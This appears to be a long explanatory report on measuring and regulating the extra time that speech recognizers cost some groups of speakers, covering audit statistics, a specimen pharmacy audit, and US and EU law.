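The simplest remedy is to resample people. The auditor draws people at random from each group, allowing repeats, until the new sample is as large as the original, and keeps all of each person's calls together. The auditor calculates the gap for several thousand such samples and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, used this approach to compare two recognizers on recordings of meetings. The interval was about twice as wide as when they resampled individual utterances.

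Ginjala and colleagues' compression study used about 7,800 recordings of Black speakers, but these came from only 180 people. Because the study resampled individual recordings rather than speakers, its confidence intervals may be too narrow. Comparing the same recordings before and after compression removes some of this problem, but some may remain because compression may have hurt recognition far more for some speakers than for others.

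### The regression behind ASR-FAIRBENCH

A mixed-effects model deals with the same problem by estimating a separate effect for each speaker. Rai, Rahangdale and colleagues (2025), in *ASR-FAIRBENCH*, use one to rank recognizers on a public leaderboard. Their method builds on mixed-effects Poisson regression, a model for counts that Liu and colleagues introduced to this field. In its basic form, it is

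log(expected errors) = log(words spoken) + group effect + speaker effect + other factors

The model assumes that speaker effects follow a bell curve centered on zero, so a few hard-to-recognize people don't automatically count as evidence that their whole group is harder to recognize. Exponentiating the difference between two group effects gives the ratio of their error rates. If one group's effect is 0.59 higher than another's, for example, the recognizer makes e^0.59, or about 1.8, times as many errors per word for that group's speakers.

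Veliche and colleagues got almost exactly this result for Black and Asian speakers with one of Meta's own recognizers. The modelled ratio was 1.81 (95% interval 1.55 to 2.11), but the raw WERs were 4.90% and 4.21%, a ratio of only 1.16. A few Asian speakers may have had very high error rates, which would raise the group's raw WER but affect the model's estimate less. An auditor should report both ratios, because the modelled one describes typical speakers, while the total time lost also depends on the worst-served ones.

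The regression is more useful to an auditor than the fairness score that Rai and colleagues calculate from it. They rescale the groups' predicted WERs so that the best group always gets 100 and the worst always gets 0. Two groups with WERs of 3.0% and 3.1% would therefore get the same pair of scores as two groups with 3% and 30%. If the differences are statistically significant, the score is then scaled down in proportion to the p-value, which is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if none existed. A p-value of 0.01 cuts the score to a fifth. P-values usually fall as a test gets larger, so the same gap could get a lower score just because the auditor collected more data.

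On this leaderboard, Whisper-tiny has a higher fairness score than Whisper-medium (65 vs. 57), but it also has a higher WER (24% vs. 6%). Someone who chose Whisper-tiny for its fairness score would have to deal with an average of 18 more errors per 100 words. Whisper-medium ranks first on the leaderboard's combined score, which also accounts for WER.

Poisson regression suits counts, such as errors or repeated attempts. For times, an auditor can fit a mixed-effects model to the logarithm of each time, or resample people. Resampling needs fewer assumptions and gives a result measured in seconds.

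### Small groups, many comparisons and overlapping identities

Herron and colleagues estimate that detecting a 10-point difference in WER takes about 35 speakers per group. The formula is

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between speakers (they assume 15 points) and δ is the difference to detect. For a two-sided test at the usual 5% level with an 80% chance of success, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. (They describe a one-sided test, which would need only 28 speakers, but a two-sided test is safer because either group might turn out to be slower.)

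The same formula works for times in seconds. If callers' times have a standard deviation of 60 seconds, detecting a 30-second gap takes about 63 people per group, and detecting a 15-second gap takes about 250. Having each person call more often helps only a little, because it doesn't reduce the differences between people.

Fair-Speech has 749 recordings of Middle Eastern and North African speakers, but they come from 17 people. Veliche and colleagues estimated that this group's error rate was 1.04 times that of Asian speakers, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.43. The difference is not significant, but the data are compatible with an error rate anywhere from 24% lower to 43% higher, so they don't show that the recognizer serves both groups equally well.

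Seven ethnic groups make 21 pairs. If the recognizer worked equally well for all seven, we would still expect about one of the 21 comparisons to look significant by chance. Veliche and colleagues found nine significant differences, including all six that involved Black speakers, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Ginjala and colleagues used, limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold that rises in equal steps to 0.05. Suppose five comparisons have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. The thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three count as findings. The fourth does not, even though it is below 0.05. Naming one main comparison in advance is better still.

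People also belong to several groups at once. On Fair-Speech, Whisper-large-v2's WER was about twice as high for men as for women, but the men were also more likely to be Black. When Herron and colleagues compared groups that differed only in gender, the gap was no longer significant. Black speakers still had higher error rates when the other traits were the same. Veliche and colleagues had found a significant gender gap even with a mixed-effects model, because the model they describe accounted for differences between speakers but not for ethnicity.

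Splitting the data by every trait soon leaves too few people to compare. Seven ethnicities, four age groups, two genders, three income levels and native or non-native English make 336 combinations, but Fair-Speech has only 593 speakers. In the study by Herron and colleagues, the worst-served combination for Whisper was a group of Native Hawaiian speakers, although Native Hawaiians overall fared much better than Black speakers. That could reflect a real problem hidden by the averages or a few unusual voices. An auditor should recruit enough people for the one or two combinations that matter most, such as older Black women, and treat surprising results for other combinations as something to test again.

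### What to adjust for

Part of a measured gap may come from how researchers collected the data. In *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) tested Whisper on taped interviews with Black residents of Princeville, North Carolina, and found a WER of 56%. WER fell to 29% when they tested 316 utterances by Princeville residents from a documentary with professional sound. This is close to the 25% to 27% they found for digital recordings from two places in Georgia.

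The tape recordings therefore probably explain a good part of the 56%. The comparison is not conclusive, because the documentary sample is small and people may speak differently to a film crew. But it weakens the evidence from Rochester, where a low error rate for Black speakers seemed to show that recording conditions did not explain the racial gap. Li and colleagues point out that the Rochester interviews were recorded digitally.

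Recording quality is unlikely to explain the whole racial gap. Fair-Speech participants all recorded themselves on mobile devices, and the gap there persisted after Ginjala and colleagues adjusted for background noise.

Differences in what people ask for can also create a gap. Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, checked this with data from Amazon's Alexa. WER was 42% higher in ZIP codes where one census group made up at least 75% of residents than in all other ZIP codes. The kinds of requests were similar, so usage did not explain the gap. Human transcribers also had more trouble with recordings from the higher-WER ZIP codes, where all three disagreed on 26% of recordings, compared with 17% elsewhere. An auditor who has people listen to calls and mark the repairs should therefore use listeners who know the dialect.

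Adjusting for the wrong variable can hide a real gap. Suppose group B takes 60 seconds longer than group A because its members repeat themselves three more times, at 20 seconds each. A regression that adjusts for the number of repeats will estimate a gap of zero.

| Factor | Adjust for it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone or phone line used in the test | Yes, or give everyone the same one | It is a feature of the test, not of the product |
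| Users' own cheap phones or noisy homes | Report results with and without | The recognizer may not be the only cause, but these users still lose the time |
| Type of task and familiarity with it | Yes | A first refill takes anyone longer than a tenth |
| Experience with voice systems | With care | People may have little experience because earlier systems failed them |
| Speaking rate with a human listener | Yes | Some people speak slowly to everyone |
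| Speaking rate with the machine | No | Slowing down may be adaptation effort |
| Accent and dialect features | No | They are often why the recognizer fails |
| Repeats, corrections and cut-offs | No | They are the time burden |

Adjusting for dialect is the most tempting mistake, because dialect often predicts errors well. If an auditor adjusted for features such as the missing "is" or "are" that Mojarad and Tang studied, the racial gap would shrink even though the recognizer worked no better for anyone. Data on these features can still show developers what to fix.

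### Wages and annual totals

Companies may want to express lost time in money. If they price it by wages, ten hours lost by someone who earns $15 an hour cost $150, and four hours lost by someone who earns $60 an hour cost $240. A company trying to reduce the total cost would help the second person first, although the first loses more than twice as much time. An hour lost by a retired person or an unpaid carer would be valued at $0. Wages also reflect past discrimination, so using them could value a group's time less because employers have underpaid its members. If a budget needs a dollar figure, the company should use the same hourly rate for everyone and report the hours alongside it.

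Annual totals depend heavily on how often people use the product. A gap of 40 seconds per task adds up to about eight hours a year for someone who does two tasks a day, but only 16 minutes for someone who does two a month. An auditor without measured usage data should report only the gap per task.

Even totals based on measured usage can mislead, because people use a product less when it works badly for them. Suppose members of group A lose 20 seconds per task and do 300 tasks a year, while members of group B lose 60 seconds per task and do only 80. Members of group A then lose 100 minutes a year and members of group B lose 80, so group B looks better off even though the product works worse for them. If they did 300 tasks a year, they would lose five hours. The auditor should report both totals for group B, and should calculate each person's total before averaging, since heavy users may have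 the least trouble.

### A specimen audit

The table shows invented results for a pharmacy's voice agent. Each group has 100 people, who each requested three refills from the agent and one comparable refill from a human operator. A refill counts as complete only if the agent placed the right order and no wrong one. The auditor chose group A as the reference in advance and calculated the intervals by resampling people.

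| Measure | Group A | Group B | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to the voice agent | 300 | 300 | |
| Completed refills | 294 (98%) | 264 (88%) | 10 points (5 to 16) |
| Calls in which the caller gave up | 4 (1%) | 24 (8%) | 7 points (3 to 11) |
| Wrong orders nobody noticed | 2 (1%) | 12 (4%) | 3 points (1 to 6) |
| Time per completed refill, including failed calls | 85 s | 140 s | 55 s (39 to 73) |
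| Same task with a human operator | 70 s | 78 s | 8 s (2 to 14) |
| Extra time with the voice agent | 15 s | 62 s | 47 s (31 to 65) |
| Median caller's average time per call | 79 s | 103 s | 24 s (15 to 34) |
| Slowest tenth of callers: average time per call | at least 115 s | at least 220 s | 105 s (65 to 150) |
| Extra attempts per call | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 (0.6 to 1.2) |
| Effort rating, 0 to 100 | 22 | 41 | 19 (12 to 26) |

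A company could use this table to advertise a gap of 24 seconds and a critic could use it to report one of 105, both correctly, but neither figure is a fair summary. A more defensible summary would be, "Group B needed 140 seconds per correct refill and group A needed 85. Subtracting the 8 extra seconds that group B also needed with a human operator leaves a gap of about 47 seconds with the voice agent (95% interval 31 to 65). Callers in group B gave up on 8% of calls, compared with 1% in group A, and more of their orders were wrong."

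### When not to trust a reported gap

- The report gives a ratio or percentage without each group's time.
- The gap has narrowed since the last audit, but only because the reference group has become slower.
- The seconds come from error rates and an assumed correction time, and the report presents them as measurements.
- The average leaves out people who gave up, or the auditor removed slow callers as outliers without finding a fault in the calls.
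- The report gives the number of recordings but not the number of people, or treats every recording as independent.
- The auditor concludes that there is no gap because the difference was not significant, and gives no interval.
- The auditor chose the groups, the reference or the headline measure after seeing the results.
- The groups did different tasks or used different equipment, or their recordings come from different collections.
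- The analysis adjusts for repeats, dialect or how slowly people spoke to the machine.
- An annual total or a dollar figure depends on usage that nobody measured.

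## Bringing time burdens into audits, law and standards

A pharmacy that found a 47-second gap between two groups of callers would generally have no legal duty to publish it, and might have no duty to close it. Choi and Choi want regulators to measure how much extra time and effort different groups spend to get the same outcome. They suggest building on New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring software. They also argue that speech technology should accommodate different ways of speaking by default, much as a building has a ramp whether or not anyone asks for one.

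Choi and Choi also propose giving speech communities control over how companies use their recordings. They call it a form of extraction when a company collects recordings of African American English to make its recognizer more robust, but the recognizer still works badly for those speakers. Community control could change who benefits from the data, but it wouldn't require anyone to measure time burdens.

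Choi and Choi set out these ideas in a few paragraphs and don't check them against the text of the law, which is narrower than they imply.

### What Local Law 144 covers

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) applies to software that issues a score, classification or recommendation and substantially helps an employer decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool in the city only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

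Voice assistants, dictation programs and pharmacy phone lines are therefore outside the law. The law covers a speech recognizer in a video interview tool only in some cases. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) excludes the output of tools that merely transcribe an interview, so the law does not apply when a recruiter reads a garbled transcript and rejects the candidate. If the tool also scores the transcript, the law applies when the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

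Choi and Choi hope to push the law's audits "beyond simple accuracy metrics", but those audits don't measure accuracy in the first place. They compare how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

In the rule's main example, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (52%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

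The law sets no minimum ratio. In another of the rule's examples, Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. The employer could still use the tool after publishing that figure, although other discrimination laws might prohibit that. The required ratios cover sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, but not disability, dialect or first language.

The law also does not make accommodation the default. Employers must tell candidates about the tool ten business days in advance and let them request an alternative selection process, but the rule explicitly does not require employers to provide one.

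### Whether a time measure would fit

An auditor could already add a time measure to these audits. Under the law, a bias audit must include "but not be limited to" a test for disparate impact, and the rule lists the calculations an audit must contain "at a minimum". The city could probably require timing for hiring tools by changing the rule, without amending the law. For a video interview, the auditor might compare how long candidates need to finish and how often the software makes them repeat an answer.

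Local Law 144 is about employment, so covering phone lines would take an amendment or a separate law. Requiring a comparison by disability or dialect would probably take one too, because the law's disparate-impact test uses the race and sex categories that employers already report to the federal government.

The impact ratio is also poorly suited to measuring time. In the invented pharmacy audit, group A completed 98% of its refills and group B completed 88%. The ratio is 0.90, above the 0.80 that US employment guidelines have long used as a rough warning sign (the "four-fifths rule"). An audit of outcomes alone would give the pharmacy little reason to worry.

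The ratio of the two times would look worse, at 0.61 (85/140), but the pharmacy could raise it to 0.80 by adding a 135-second announcement to every call, which would leave the 55-second gap unchanged. A legal limit on the time gap should therefore be in seconds.

The rule also doesn't require a margin of error. In one of its examples, the tool selected seven of 17 Native American women who applied, for an impact ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. Under a time rule that copied this approach, one slow or fast caller could determine whether a company passes.

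### How the city has enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32 audits. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of them never reached the agency.

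The agency had received only two complaints about hiring tools in that period (Hoodline, 2026). The misrouted calls may explain part of this, but complaints would probably be an even worse guide to temporal taxation. A caller who needs 140 seconds for a refill has no way of knowing that other people need 85. An agency that waited for complaints would mostly hear about total failures, so it would have to place its own test calls, as the Comptroller's staff did.

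The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and now has more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new Research and Analytics Division that gives it more capacity for data-based investigations. It is not yet clear whether the agency will use that capacity to check an audit's statistics.

### New York's proposed customer service rule

The same agency has since proposed a rule that comes closer to what Choi and Choi want. It would require companies to tell customers when they are dealing with an automated system and to let them talk to a person instead. Automated systems would also have to help in a "reasonable and timely manner" and avoid sending people back to menus that don't answer their question, according to *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026). The rule would cover any company doing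 business in the city, with penalties of $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that.

New York City's proposed rule would cover phone menus as well as chatbots, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*, so it would reach the kind of pharmacy line that Local Law 144 leaves out. One of the public comments is about such a line. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an anonymous New Yorker who wanted only a voicemail inbox but had to yell at a pharmacy's phone system for more than four minutes to leave a message. If there was a problem with the insurance or the dose, the caller could go to the pharmacy in person or give up on the prescription.

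The proposal would also make companies keep some useful counts. According to Brinsa's site, Chatbots Behaving Badly, these include interactions the system resolved without a transfer and interactions with customers who had used it in the previous 72 hours. A high repeat rate would be a sign of failed calls. But someone who needs four attempts within a single call would count once, and someone who gives up for good wouldn't be counted as a repeat customer. The logs also don't show whether the person who eventually answered solved the problem.

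None of the reported provisions requires a comparison between groups. A phone line that helps most callers quickly might pass as "timely" even if callers with a particular accent need twice as long. The city could fix much of this problem by asking large companies to run a timed test with the groups most likely to have trouble.

The rule was still a proposal in mid-November 2026, with a public hearing scheduled for 19 November. The city's consumer law also bans "unconscionable" practices, but WilmerHale notes that the agency must complete a lengthy rulemaking process before it can challenge one. A bill introduced on 12 November would remove that step. It would cover practices that unfairly take advantage of a consumer's lack of "knowledge, ability, experience or capacity". That might include a company that knew its phone line failed people with speech disabilities and kept it because those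 callers gave up on refunds, but it probably wouldn't include ordinary recognition errors.

### Other laws that might apply

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Law | Status | Could extra time alone be a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | In force | No, the duties are to audit, publish and notify |
| New York's customer service rule | Proposed | Possibly, if help is not "timely" |
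| Americans with Disabilities Act | In force | Possibly, if the delay makes the service less effective for disabled people |
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (employment) | In force, but federal agencies have pulled back from disparate-impact cases | Unlikely, unless the time affects pay, ratings or promotion |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment | Unlikely |
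| European Accessibility Act | Applies since June 2025 | Unlikely, but having no alternative to speech could be |

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) offers the best legal argument in the United States. Its regulations require public bodies to give disabled people an equal opportunity to get the same result from a service as others, and to communicate with them as effectively as with everyone else. A caller with aphasia who needs four attempts to renew food assistance could argue that the phone line fails both requirements, especially if there is no quick way to reach a person. No court seems to have ruled on a case about recognition delays alone, so it is unclear how long a delay would have to be to violate the ADA.

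Such a claim may still succeed even if the speaker got the result in the end. In *American Council of the Blind v. Paulson* (2008), a federal appeals court held that the design of US banknotes, which blind people cannot tell apart by touch, denied them meaningful access to money, even though many had found ways to cope, such as relying on other people. Repeating a sentence four times on a phone line is also a way of coping, although the case concerned banknotes and was brought under a related disability law.

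Choi and Choi criticize the ADA for making individuals request accommodation. This requirement applies mostly to employment. For new buildings, the law already requires access from the start, and its regulations require automated phone systems to work with the relay services that deaf people use. Accommodation by default would extend an idea already in disability law, but it would not help most speakers of African American English or people with a foreign accent, because a dialect or accent is not in itself a disability.

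Those speakers would have to rely on laws against race or national-origin discrimination. In employment, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it harms one group more and the employer cannot justify it as necessary for the business, which is called disparate impact. In April 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) then moved to close charges based only on disparate impact. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations for organizations that receive federal money.

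An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws. Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). But a worker would normally need to show some effect on the job. A clerk whose productivity rating falls because dictation takes longer has a better case than one who only finds the extra time tiresome. Customers are in a weaker position than workers, because federal law on race discrimination by private businesses generally requires proof of intent.

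### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

Speech recognition errors can become an employment matter. In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups filed a complaint with Colorado's civil rights agency and the EEOC, as their co-counsel Public Justice (2025) announced. They represented D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who speaks with a deaf accent and worked for the software company Intuit. Intuit had turned her down for a promotion after an automated video interview on HireVue's platform.

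The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) describes trouble with speech recognition well before the interview. Intuit used software to measure how closely its tax advisers followed a script on the phone. D.K. got low scores because the software misheard her, although customers rated her highly. When she raised the problem, her supervisors said they couldn't measure the score more accurately, and Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat.

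In 2024, Intuit invited D.K. to a video interview for the promotion and said the questions were "timed". Parts of the spoken instructions had no subtitles. According to the complaint, she asked for human captioning and did not get it. After rejecting her, Intuit advised her to be more concise and to "practice active listening".

The complaint claims a lost promotion rather than lost minutes, but under a time limit, lost minutes can lead to a lost promotion. If everyone has the same few minutes and one candidate spends part of them working out what the question was, she has less time to answer, and a scoring system records only a weaker answer.

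The evidence about the interview software is less direct than that about the phone scores. The complaint argues that HireVue's technology was likely to mistranscribe D.K.'s speech, citing research in which several speech recognizers got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard of hearing speakers. This research makes the allegation plausible but can't show what the software did with her answers.

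HireVue has denied the allegations (New England Biz Law Update, 2025). No ruling, finding or settlement seems to have become public by December 2026. The EEOC keeps charges confidential, so the lack of news doesn't mean the agencies rejected the complaint. The EEOC's retreat from disparate impact may weaken the part about race, but the complaint also makes separate disability claims, including one about the failure to provide captions.

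### European law

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems by their use. Software that evaluates job candidates or decides who is eligible for public benefits is high-risk, but a pharmacy's voice agent normally isn't. Providers of high-risk systems must check their training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and state the system's accuracy in the instructions. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how the system performs for particular groups.

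The Act doesn't mention correction time, but it doesn't limit "performance" to accuracy. A provider could reasonably report seconds per completed task for each group, and a technical standard could specify that measure. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the revised timetable delays them until 2 December 2027 for recruitment and similar uses, so companies don't yet have to produce the information. The delay doesn't affect the separate duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system.

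The European Accessibility Act covers consumer banking, online shopping, ticket machines and several other products and services. If using one of them requires speech, the company generally has to offer a way to use it without speaking. A bank with a voice-only phone line could therefore be in breach even if the line works quickly, while a bank with a very slow recognizer might comply if customers can use a keypad instead. Alternatives to speech would help many people with speech disabilities, but the Act, like the ADA, protects disabled people and not speakers of a particular dialect.

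### Rules and standards that already count time

Regulators can draw on an existing international standard, ISO 9241-11, to count users' time. It defines usability as how far specified users can achieve specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Efficiency means the resources used, including time and human effort, in relation to the results. An auditor can name people with aphasia as the specified users and a correct refill as the goal. The standard doesn't set a limit on how long the task may take.

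The International Telecommunication Union's standards body, ITU-T, has published a list of parameters for phone services with spoken dialogue (Supplement 24 to its P-series recommendations). It includes the length of the call, the delay before each reply, the number of turns and the share of turns the user spends on corrections, as well as word error rate and task success. A city could adopt these definitions to avoid disputes with companies over what counts as a turn, and ask for separate results for each group of speakers.

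Under the US Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency that wants to collect the same information from ten or more people has to estimate how long it will take them to respond. The Act defines burden as time, effort or money, so the estimate fits temporal taxation well. But agencies usually report an average, which doesn't show how long the slowest people take.

The closest legal precedent is probably the US system of telephone relay services, which let deaf people and people with speech disabilities make calls. Federal law requires the service to be functionally equivalent to what people without those disabilities have, which in effect makes them the reference group. The Federal Communications Commission has required relay centers to answer 85% of calls within ten seconds. It also requires captions on internet-based calls to keep up with the conversation, and in 2020 it proposed numerical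 measures of their delay and accuracy.

Relay services receive public money, so the commission can refuse to pay a provider that is too slow. A city has less power over a pharmacy, but the example shows that a regulator can set a time limit in seconds for a communication service without first deciding what each second is worth.

### A specimen requirement

The following requirement is for the automated refill line of a large pharmacy chain. The numbers are illustrative.

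| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Outcome | One correct refill order, with no wrong order before it |
| Groups | People with a speech disability, speakers of African American English, and people whose first language is not English; at least 100 volunteers each, who describe themselves |
| Metric | Seconds per correct refill, including failed calls, minus the seconds the same group needs with a human operator |
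| Reference group | At least 100 native speakers of mainstream American English without a speech disability; the same definition in every test |
| Thresholds | At most 30 seconds longer than the reference group; completion at most 3 percentage points lower; unnoticed wrong orders at most 2 points higher |
| Version tested | The system customers use, after compression, with the same language model, pause length and retry limit |
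| Retest | Every 12 months, and before any major change to that system |
| Route to a human | A key that works at any point, and an offer of transfer after two failed attempts; nine in ten callers in every group reach a person within two minutes |
| Publication | Each group's results, the number of people and the 95% intervals |

The line fails if the whole interval for a gap is above the threshold and passes if the whole interval is below it. If the interval includes the threshold, the pharmacy has to test more people. Without this rule, a company could avoid failing by testing too few people to get a clear result.

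In the invented audit, the line fails on time, where the gap is 47 seconds (interval 31 to 65), and on completed refills, where the gap is 10 points (5 to 16). The gap in wrong orders is 3 points, but its interval of 1 to 6 includes the threshold of 2, so the pharmacy would need more callers to determine whether the line fails on that measure too.

The version tested matters because compression can widen the gap. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* reports that storing the weights less precisely left the ranking of models unchanged in 11 of 12 comparisons, when models were ranked by the ratio between the worst-served and best-served groups' error rates. A pharmacy could therefore use tests of the original models to draw up a shortlist, at least among similar models, but it still has to measure the gap in the version it puts on the phone.

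Callers must be able to reach a human without using the recognizer, since it may not understand some of them even when they say "representative." Timing should also continue until the operator has placed the order. If the pharmacy stopped timing at the transfer, it could improve its results by sending callers the system struggles to understand to a long queue. Giving the operator the details already collected saves the caller from starting again.

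A benefits office could use the same requirement with a renewed claim as the outcome, perhaps with a stricter limit on failures and a looser one on time. For a smart speaker that plays music, applying the requirement would probably not be worth the effort unless disabled users depend on the device.

### Objections to regulation

Companies may object that they don't know their customers' race, dialect or disabilities, and that customers don't want to tell them. This is a good reason not to demand the information from every caller. A timed test avoids the problem because its participants are paid volunteers who describe themselves for the test. Guessing people's ethnicity from their voices would be worse than asking, since the guesses might be wrong for the same speakers whose words the recognizer gets wrong.

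Some volunteers will decline to answer or fit none of the categories. New York's hiring rule handles this by requiring the auditor to report how many people the calculations leave out (250 in its main example). An auditor measuring time burdens also has to find people who have stopped using phone systems, for example through disability groups and community organizations, which adds to the cost.

Cost is a more serious objection. Paying $20 to each participant in four groups of 100 costs $8,000. If each participant makes four calls and a listener spends three minutes checking each one, the checking takes 80 hours. A national chain can easily afford this, but an independent pharmacy can't.

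Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, raises related concerns for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The testimony is about a package of AI bills before New York's city council, not about time audits. Tomkowitz argues that broad definitions could cover routine customer service tools, that small firms would struggle with overlapping rules, and that regulators should focus on clearly defined high-risk uses. A time rule could reasonably take the same focus and begin with services such as prescriptions, benefits and banking, where callers have a lot to lose and often have no equally good alternative.

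The supplier of the voice agent should also pay for most of the testing, because it can spread the cost over all its customers. Local Law 144's rule similarly already lets several employers share one bias audit if they contribute their own data or have never used the tool. The European Accessibility Act goes further and exempts the smallest service businesses.

A shared test can miss problems that a pharmacy creates itself, for example by shortening how long the system waits when a caller pauses. A small pharmacy could rely on the supplier's test if it keeps the supplier's settings, and ask the supplier to repeat part of the test if it changes them. Small pharmacies should still have to give callers a way to reach a human, because that matters more to callers than a published table.

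Companies could also meet a time limit by cutting safety checks. Suppose the pharmacy's agent reads orders back mainly to group B, because its confidence scores are lower for their speech. The company removes those read-backs, which saves group B 20 seconds per call and changes nothing for group A. Unnoticed wrong orders in group B rise from 12 to 45 per 300 calls. Even so, group B's time per correct refill falls from 140 seconds to 134, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 55 seconds to 49.

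Counting only correct refills is therefore not enough. The separate limit on wrong orders catches the change, because 15% of group B's calls now end in an unnoticed mistake, compared with 1% of group A's. A company could still train its system on the test tasks or treat test callers better than real ones. An agency can make both harder by changing the drug names each year and placing some calls without warning.

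The specimen sets no limit on how long the reference group's calls may take, because a pharmacy may have good reasons to add a safety check for everyone. A regulator could ask the company to explain any large increase in the published times.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody has agreed on a threshold. Thirty seconds and three percentage points are both guesses. Tomkowitz reasonably argues that businesses should know the standard before enforcement begins. A city that fined companies for a gap it had never defined would risk lawsuits and probably lose some of them.

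Regulators have used imperfect thresholds for decades. The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb, and the ten-second limit for answering relay calls could reasonably have been twelve. A city could start by requiring large companies to measure and publish their gaps for two years, penalizing only those that failed to do so or gave callers no way to reach a person. It could then base the limits on the results, including what the best phone lines had achieved and how long the same callers needed with a person.
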